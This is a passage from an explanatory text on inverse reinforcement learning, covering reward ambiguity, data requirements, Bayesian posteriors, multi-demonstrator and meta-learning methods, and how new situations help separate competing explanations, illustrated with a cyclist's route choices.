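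Retraining is a more direct test. The researcher learns a reward from demonstrations, changes the environment, trains a new policy on the learned reward, and scores that policy under the true reward. The table shows the results for the first woman, using soft policies at β = 1 and discounted returns.

| Reward used for training | Return before the swap | Return after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| True reward (left room worth 4) | 3.50 | 3.50 |
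| 3.6 for turning left | 3.50 | 0.10 |
| IQ-Learn's choice with a weak penalty | 3.50 | 1.63 |
| Constant reward | 1.80 | 1.80 |

Before the swap, the first three rewards are indistinguishable. After it, IQ-Learn's reward does slightly worse than a constant reward that contains no information about her. This is a toy example built to expose the problem, and the even split might do better in other environments. But it shows why a retraining test should include a constant reward and an unchanged copy of the old policy as baselines. Without them, a researcher can't tell whether the learned reward contributed anything.

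Both tests require the true reward, so they can evaluate a method on a benchmark but can't confirm a conclusion about a real person. The nearest equivalent for a person is to predict how she will respond to a change before it happens, then see what she does. For example, before the new cycle lane on the main street opens, an observer of the cyclist could write down how often they expect her to use it.

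### The extra error from few demonstrations

So far the observer has known the policy exactly. With a handful of trajectories, the policy is uncertain too, and the logarithm in the reward formula magnifies errors in small probabilities. If a target chooses between two actions n times and takes the preferred one with probability p, the standard error of the estimated gap in Q-values is roughly

1 / ( β · √( n · p · (1 − p) ) )

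The table shows how many visits to the same state bring this error down to 0.1, with β = 1.

| Chance of the preferred action | True gap in Q-values | Visits needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 400 |
| 73% | 1.0 | about 500 |
| 90% | 2.2 | about 1,100 |
| 97% | 3.6 | about 3,900 |
| 99.9% | 6.9 | about 100,000 |

Strong preferences take the most data to measure, because their strength shows only in how often the person makes the rare choice. They are easy to imitate, though. After watching the first woman go left a few times, an imitator can always go left, and its average return of 3.6 is slightly higher than hers. An observer who wants to know whether the gap is 3.6 or 6.9 needs to see how often she goes right, and in ten visits she would most likely never do so.

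These figures are for one state. Cao and colleagues' basic estimator counts how often the target takes each action in each state. It is certain to find the true policy only if every state recurs infinitely often. A single ride provides far less data than that, so most of the estimated reward comes from how the method generalizes and from its default values for unseen actions.

The formula contains the average value of the next state, so errors in the estimated dynamics also matter. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, state values can differ by up to 10. For a fixed V, about 2,000 observations of a state-action pair are then enough to bring the standard error of γE[V(s')] down to 0.1, even in the worst case. Estimating the whole set of compatible rewards is harder because it requires accuracy for every possible V at once. With 100 states, a standard bound on the error in the transition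 probabilities gives about 200,000 observations per pair.

An observer can get those observations through practice, but practice doesn't show what the target would choose. With a good simulator and one demonstration, the observer may know the dynamics almost perfectly and still be mostly guessing at the log π term.

*Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses least squares to select one reward from the compatible set and bounds its error for a finite amount of data. It also gives minimax results, which concern the lowest worst-case error that any method can guarantee. The analysis must account for the dependence between successive steps of a trajectory and for how errors in the estimated policy carry over into the reward.

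Rawat and Rust describe another guarantee, for GLADIUS, a method by Kang and colleagues (2025). GLADIUS trains one network for Q and another for the expected value of the next state, and it needs no separate model of the dynamics. Its error shrinks in proportion to 1/T + 1/N, where T is the number of training steps and N is the amount of data. The proof assumes that the networks can represent the true functions and that the observer already knows the reward of one anchor action in every state. If the assumed anchor rewards are wrong, more data will bring the estimate closer to the wrong reward.

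## What an observer must assume and can add

An observer who assumes the wrong anchor reward, or is wrong about how the target makes decisions, will be misled no matter how much data they have. The soft model assumes that the cyclist takes better options more often than worse ones. Without some such assumption, the observer can't even tell from her rides which of two routes she prefers.

### Preferences and planning errors

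In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), Armstrong and Mindermann split an agent into a reward and a planner. The planner is whatever turns the reward into a policy, including the agent's biases, habits and mistakes. The observer sees only the policy, and many combinations of planner and reward produce the same policy.

Suppose the cyclist takes the river path every evening, whatever else changes in town. Each row of the table explains her behaviour perfectly.

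| Planner | Reward for the river path | Reward for the main street |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the option with the highest reward | 1 | 0 |
| Picks the option with the lowest reward | 0 | 1 |
| Follows a fixed habit and ignores the reward | anything | anything |

This problem is more fundamental than the one with the two doors, where swapping the rooms showed which reward was right. The observer could know what the cyclist would do in every possible town and still not know whether she likes the river.

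Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation that fits doesn't help. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. For any planner and reward that explain the cyclist's behaviour, running the planner on the reward gives her policy, so the policy needs hardly any more code than the pair. A few more lines turn the policy's code into the habit in the last row, with a reward of zero, or into a reward of 1 for whatever she does, with a planner that maximizes immediate reward. These empty explanations are therefore almost as simple as the simplest possible one. The true explanation may well be longer, because it must also specify which of her turns were mistakes.

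The argument matters less to an observer who only wants predictions. All three rows predict the same rides, so a city can forecast traffic with any of them. But a friend who wants to suggest a better route needs to know which row is right, because what would be better for the rider differs from row to row.

The simplicity result also leaves room for knowledge about people. It ignores differences of a few lines of code and concerns all possible agents, whereas an observer of a cyclist knows a lot about human beings. For example, assuming that β is positive rules out the second and third rows. But the observer still has to supply that knowledge, because the recordings don't contain it.

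The observer can also study the planner in a task where the reward is known. If the cyclist agrees to reach the station as fast as she can, her wrong turns show how she misjudges distances, and the observer can allow for these errors when interpreting her rides home. The method fails if she makes different mistakes when she isn't in a hurry.

Researchers have also tried to infer people's mistakes and preferences together. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) cites several such attempts, including 2016 work on ignorant and inconsistent agents, and points out that they all assume a fixed policy, although people often learn as they go.

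### A target that is still learning

Suppose the cyclist has just moved to town. She takes the river path on five of her first ten evenings, while she tries out different routes, and on nine of the next ten. An observer who pools all twenty evenings gets a rate of 70%, which corresponds to a gap in Q-values of 0.85 with β = 1. The last ten evenings alone give a gap of 2.20.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues ask what an observer can learn from a target that sees its rewards and improves. The observer sees only the target's actions and has to guess the reward after each one. The answer depends on how the target learns.

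One model assumes only that the target is a no-regret learner, meaning that its average regret per choice falls towards zero as the number of choices grows. Regret is the total reward the target would have received from always making the best choice, minus the total it actually received.

The observer can then find the best action by assigning a reward of 1 to the target's last action and 0 to all others. Anyone who acts on this guess repeats the target's choices one step late, so with rewards between 0 and 1, their total loss is at most the target's regret plus 1. If the regret grows as √T, the average loss is at most 0.11 per ride after 100 rides and about 0.01 after 10,000. This bound applies only to the average, so the target's latest choice may still be an experiment. With many states, the observer repeats the last action seen in each one, and the extra 1 becomes the number of states.

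There is no such guarantee for the reward itself. Suppose the target takes the river path every evening from the start. It has no regret if the river path is worth 1 and the main street 0, or if both are worth 0.5. Any guess at the reward is wrong by a fixed amount in at least one of these cases, however many identical evenings the observer sees.

The second model is a learner that converges to Boltzmann choice. It applies the softmax, with rationality β, to its current estimate of the reward, and the estimate approaches the true reward over time. Its occasional worse choices therefore carry information about the size of the gaps. If p_t(a) is the share of choices so far that went to action a, the observer's estimate is

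R_t(a) = (1/β) · [ log p_t(a) − average of log p_t over all actions ]

Subtracting the average fixes the constant that the data can't determine. The early experiments stay in the frequencies, but their share keeps shrinking. If the learner's accumulated error grows as √T, the observer's average error shrinks roughly as 1/√T, apart from a logarithmic factor. With many states, the same method recovers only the differences between Q-values in each state, so the ambiguity about rewards remains.

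This result is of little use with only a handful of rides. With two options, a gap of 1 and β = 1, the part of the bound due to the observer's limited data is still about 1.1 after 1,000 choices and about 0.13 after 100,000, at 95% confidence. The actual error would usually be much smaller, since around 500 choices by a target that has finished learning give a standard error of 0.1. The bound also requires the observer to know β and to see every option chosen at least once. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that the model poorly matches people's limited abilities, because a perfect Boltzmann chooser has to know the exact values of options that it then chooses at random.

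### Probabilities for many rewards

A few rides are compatible with many rewards, so an observer can do better by keeping all of them and assigning each a probability. Ramachandran and Amir framed IRL this way in 2007. The observer starts with a prior P(r), which states how plausible each reward is before any rides, and updates it with the recorded choices:

P(r | rides) ∝ P(r) · Π π_r(a|s)

Here π_r is the policy the target would follow under reward r, and the product is over the recorded steps. The result is called the posterior.

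Suppose the cyclist's gap between the river path and the main street is 0, 1 or 2, each equally likely beforehand, and β = 1. She takes the river path on a given evening with probability 0.50, 0.73 or 0.88, respectively. After one river ride, the posterior probability of each gap is its ride probability divided by the sum of all three. After five river rides, the calculation is the same, but with each ride probability raised to the fifth power.

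| River rides seen, out of as many evenings | Gap 0 | Gap 1 | Gap 2 | Predicted chance of the river path next time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 70% |
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 74% |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.27 | 0.69 | 82% |

An observer who reports only the best-fitting gap would answer 2 and predict 88% whether they had seen one ride or five. The posterior shows that this answer is little better than a guess after one ride but has reasonable support after five.

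The observer quickly learns which route she prefers, but takes much longer to learn how strongly she prefers it. If the prior also includes gaps of −1 and −2, which would mean she prefers the main street, the probability of a negative gap is 16% after one ride and 0.2% after five. The upper end of the range depends on the prior. If we add a gap of 5 to the original three possibilities, its probability after five rides is 56%, and the probability of a gap of 2 drops to 31%.

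The same is true of rewards that produce identical behaviour. If the observer of the woman with two doors initially thinks she is equally likely to value the turn or the room, the probabilities are still equal after a thousand visits. The posterior shows this ambiguity but doesn't resolve it. In larger problems, the observer can't list every reward, so algorithms draw samples from the posterior. This is slow because each new candidate reward may require solving the decision problem again.

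An unknown β adds another ambiguity. With two options, the probability of choosing the better one is 1/(1 + exp(−β × gap)), which depends only on the product of β and the gap. If she takes the river path 88% of the time, the product is about 2. She may have a gap of 2 and β = 1, or a milder preference, with a gap of 1, that she follows more consistently, with β = 2. If the observer starts out considering the two explanations equally likely, they will stay equally likely however many times she chooses between the paths.

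Longer tasks have the same problem. In a proof about IRL from several people, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev and Pedarsani, 2025) multiplies each person's reward by β and gets an ordinary soft policy for the scaled reward. Ratios are safer because the scale cancels. If β is the same for both choices, an observer who doesn't know β can still say that she cares twice as much about avoiding the hill as about the river.

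### Demonstrators with different skills

Other people's rides may help to separate a rider's preferences from carelessness. IRLEED, a method by Beliaev and Pedarsani, assumes that all demonstrators share one true reward but perceive it differently. Demonstrator i acts on the true reward plus a personal bias ε_i, with a personal precision β_i. The algorithm estimates the reward, biases and precisions together.

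Like maximum-entropy IRL, the algorithm compares observed features, such as climbs per ride, with the model's predictions, but it does so separately for each rider. A mismatch changes the shared reward in proportion to β_i, so a rider with β = 3 has six times as much influence as one with β = 0.5. The algorithm lowers a rider's β when the model's rides score higher than the rider's own under the reward attributed to that rider, and raises β when the model's rides score lower. Ordinary maximum-entropy IRL averages everyone's behaviour, including the mistakes.

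But this model has more unknowns than the data can determine. With ten riders and three features, the rides determine at most three numbers per rider, or 30 in all. The model has 43 unknowns: three for the shared reward, 30 for the biases and ten for the precisions. Beliaev and Pedarsani prove that the true reward is one of the best fits, but not the only one. With a single rider, an observer can't tell the shared reward from her bias using the rides alone.

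IRLEED is particularly risky when the target's tastes differ from everyone else's. If nine riders avoid hills and the tenth seeks them out, the model can treat her preference as an error in perceiving the reward it assumes all ten share. If all ten overestimate the danger of the main street, it can treat the danger as real. IRLEED assumes an answer to Armstrong and Mindermann's question of whether a difference is a bias or a preference.

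### Demonstrations of related tasks

An observer may have only two recordings of the target's current task but hundreds of recordings of related tasks. *Generalize and Guide* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) studied this situation with simulated robots, using between 2 and 25 demonstrations of each target task and 200 of each related task. The learner could practise the target task but not the related ones.

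MPG changes GAIL's discriminator so that it receives a whole demonstration along with a state-action pair, and estimates whether the pair comes from an expert at the demonstrated task. Positive examples combine a demonstration with a pair from the same task, while negative examples use a pair from another task or from the learner's own practice. The discriminator can therefore learn from hundreds of recordings how to judge whether a movement fits a task, and then apply this to a task with only two recordings.

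A second network estimates p(s), the distance in time between a state and the states that experts visit. Training sets p to zero at the expert's states and pushes it up elsewhere, but doesn't let it rise by more than a fixed amount ζ per step. The reward is

r = d(s,a) + λ · [ p(s) − p(s') ]

where d is the discriminator's output. The second part rewards the learner for getting closer to the expert's states. It has the form of potential shaping without discounting, so it mainly guides practice and adds nothing to what an observer knows about the goal.

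The table gives success rates for six of the nine tasks.

| Task | Target demonstrations | MPG | Best of nine other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a door | 2 | 97% | 50% |
| Maze | 2 | 94% | 96% |
| Opening a drawer | 5 | 94% | 66% |
| Locking a door | 10 | 58% | 52% |
| Pulling a lever | 25 | 93% | 52% |
| Stacking blocks | 25 | 62% | 26% |

MPG averaged 81.2% across all nine tasks, 24.7 percentage points above the best alternative for each task. GAIL had the same data but averaged 35.9%. It used the related demonstrations only as examples of what not to do, so it may have learned to penalize movements the tasks share. When Liu and Zhang removed the related tasks from MPG, its performance dropped in most environments to about the level of the distance reward alone.

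In block stacking, success improved when the number of related tasks rose from two to four, but not when it rose further to eight. The number of related tasks made little difference in lever pulling. With 200 demonstrations of the target task, MPG no longer had a clear advantage.

Liu and Zhang did not test a target very different from the earlier ones. They state that MPG needs related demonstrations from the same domain and the same agent. A discriminator trained on commuters who avoid hills would probably give a low score to a cyclist who climbs one for exercise, and two recordings of her might not be enough to correct it. They also warn that the reward can't train a new policy from scratch, because it developed alongside the old one. A related method that trained its discriminator in advance and then froze it averaged only 14.6%, because the policy learned to exploit it. An observer should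 therefore not treat MPG's reward as a description of what the demonstrator wants, even where the robot succeeds.

### Models of many agents

An observer can learn from other agents instead of from other tasks. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to infer both what simulated pedestrians want and what they believe. The distinction matters because a cyclist who thinks the main street is closed will avoid it even if she likes it.

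The simulated town has 24 destinations of six kinds, such as places to eat. Every destination is open, but some pedestrians wrongly believe that certain ones are closed. For each walk, a pedestrian picks a kind of activity, then a matching destination they believe is open, and takes a nearly shortest path there. The model receives ten earlier walks by the same pedestrian, five recent ones and the current walk so far. If a pedestrian used to visit a café often but has recently stopped, the model can infer that they may think it has closed.

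The model first estimates the pedestrian's preferences and beliefs. A separate part then predicts the destination from those estimates and the current path, without access to the earlier walks. An observer can therefore change an estimate and see how the prediction changes. When Doering and colleagues replaced a pedestrian's estimated preferences with those for another activity, the predicted probability of destinations for that activity rose by 14 to 34 percentage points on average.

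Training used 2,040 walks by 15 pedestrians. The table compares the model's accuracy on them with its accuracy on pedestrians it had never seen.

| Method | Half the walk seen, known pedestrians | Half the walk seen, new pedestrians | Whole walk seen, known pedestrians | Whole walk seen, new pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent destination | 12% | 15% | 12% | 15% |
| Doering and colleagues' model | 36% | 36% | 56% | 57% |

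The model did as well on new pedestrians as on familiar ones, but the new ones differed only in their tastes. They decided and walked the same way. A pedestrian would break the model's assumptions by wandering around before choosing a destination, or by wanting something outside the six categories, which the model can't represent. The training data also contained every pedestrian's true preferences and beliefs, which recordings of real people don't include.

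The model didn't need accurate estimates of the pedestrians' beliefs to predict their destinations. A version without the belief estimate predicted them about equally well, to within one percentage point. The full model was weak at finding false beliefs. It scored 33% on a measure combining how many it found with how many of its claims were right. An observer who judged the model only by its predictions could easily trust its account of the pedestrians' beliefs too much.

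*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents ROTE, a method that predicts actions without inferring preferences or beliefs. ROTE uses a language model to write short Python programs that could have produced the observed actions, then applies Bayesian inference to the programs. Each program predicts one action at a time. ROTE gives that action a probability of 1 − ε and divides ε equally among the others. With six actions and ε = 0.1, a correct prediction has a probability of 0.9 and a wrong one 0.02, so each miss makes a program 45 times less likely relative to one that was right, and three misses in twenty steps almost eliminate it.

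The language model supplies general knowledge about routines, so ROTE can work with little data from the target. After observing about twenty steps in a grid world where agents patrolled or moved coloured blocks, ROTE was up to 50% more accurate than the alternatives. It also predicted human players' next actions about as well as other people did, though people were better at anticipating some goal-directed behaviour, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner.

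When an agent moved to a new environment, ROTE applied the programs it had already found. Its accuracy fell but remained above that of the other methods. Reusing programs works if the agent keeps the same routine. Like a clone, a program such as "turn left at the bridge" won't predict a change of route when the main street gets a protected lane. ROTE also favours short programs, which is reasonable for predicting actions but, by Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, doesn't help divide a program into what the agent wants and how it plans.

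### A shorter planning horizon

An observer also has to decide how far ahead the target looks. It seems natural to use the true discount factor γ₀ if it is known, but Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that a smaller one often works better. They bound the loss from learning a reward with discount factor γ and following the best policy for it. With N recorded state-action pairs, a maximum reward of R per step and a probability of at least 1 − δ, the loss is at most

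2R/(1−γ)² · √( log(|S|·|Π_γ|/δ) / 2N ) + R(γ₀ − γ) / ( (1−γ₀)(1−γ) )

|Π_γ| is the number of policies that could be optimal for an agent with discount factor γ. The first term is the error from limited data. It grows with γ because a learner that looks further ahead can explain the same few choices in more ways. The second term is the error from looking less far ahead than the target does, and it disappears when γ = γ₀.

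Xu and colleagues tested two classic IRL algorithms on four kinds of grid task, with ten environments of each kind and a true discount factor of 0.99. They measured error by counting the states in which the learned policy chose a different action from the expert. The best discount factor was below 0.99 for every task and every amount of data. An observer who doesn't know the true reward can find a good discount factor by learning from 80% of the recorded pairs with each of 20 candidate values and testing on the rest. This did almost as well as choosing the discount factor with full knowledge of the expert's policy.

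Less data does not always call for a shorter horizon, however. The best discount factor was high with very few pairs, fell sharply as the data increased, and then rose again. Xu and colleagues explain that when most states are missing from the data, looking ahead is the only way to extend the expert's choices to them, and this is worth some overfitting.

The bound doesn't predict this pattern. With 100 states and fewer than about 50 pairs, it is smallest when γ = 0. Its count of policies also looks doubtful, because it allows only one policy at γ = 0, yet if every state and action can have its own reward, even an agent that never looks ahead can follow any policy. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the theorem, but only for small grids and for copying actions.

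A short horizon has another drawback for an observer. At γ = 0, the observer must infer that the woman with the two doors likes the turn itself, so the learned reward can fail when someone swaps the rooms. Cross-validation on the original recordings can't reveal this, because it tests only how well familiar choices are predicted. The method also relies on the recordings resembling the states that matter later. If the target plans further ahead in a new task than in the old one, a horizon chosen on the old task will be too short.

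### New situations and questions

More recordings of the same choice can't separate explanations that predict it equally well. Suppose the cyclist takes the river path either because she likes the water or because she dislikes traffic. Assume that β = 1 and that either reason would give the river path an advantage of 2 on an ordinary evening. The table shows what an observer who considers both reasons equally likely would learn from three situations.

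| Her options | Chance of the riverside route if she likes water | Chance if she dislikes traffic | Probability that she likes water after one riverside choice | After five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet river path or busy main street | 88% | 88% | 50% | 50% |
| Quiet river path or main street with a protected lane | 88% | 50% | 64% | 94% |
| Busy riverside road or quiet back street | 88% | 12% | 88% | over 99.9% |

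An observer learns more from one choice in the last situation than from a thousand in the first, and should therefore look for situations in which the remaining explanations make different predictions. The observer doesn't always have to create them, since roadworks, a flood or a new cycle lane may already have done so.

New situations can also separate β from the strength of a preference. Suppose the observer can lengthen the river path by c minutes with a diversion, and her preference for the river is worth G minutes of extra riding. She then takes it with probability

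1 / ( 1 + exp(−β(G − c)) )

With no diversion she takes it 88% of the time, so βG is 2. If she chooses each route equally often when the diversion takes four minutes, G must be 4, whatever the value of β. That makes β 0.5 per minute. An observer could not have worked out G and β separately from a hundred evenings without a diversion. The calculation assumes that β stays the same and that she judges the four minutes correctly.

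Choices near this balance point are also the most informative about the size of a preference, because measuring it from lopsided choices takes many more evenings. When a preference is strong, an observer can use the diversion to bring the choices closer to balance.

Decisions made under uncertainty can provide similar information. Abdel Sadek and colleagues cite work by Laidlaw and Russell that found such decisions useful for inferring preferences. Suppose the cyclist knows only the chance that the river path is flooded. If she takes the path when that chance is below 20% and avoids it when it is higher, then her expected loss and gain balance at 20%. A flooded path is therefore four times as bad for her as a dry one is good, both compared with the main street. If she always knew whether the path was flooded, she would avoid it when it was, and the observer would never learn this ratio.

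Sometimes the observer can ask the cyclist about a street she has never used or a cycle lane the city hasn't built, or have her choose between two whole rides instead of directions at one turning. As with situations, the best question is one that would get different answers under the remaining explanations. Asking about the busy riverside road would distinguish someone who loves water from someone who fears traffic, whereas both would say yes to "Do you like your route?"

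Her answers are behaviour too, so the observer needs a model of how they relate to her preferences. She may misjudge what she would do, or describe the cyclist she would like to be. If she says she would ride by the river even in heavy traffic and then takes the back street, the observer must decide whether the answer or the ride was the mistake.
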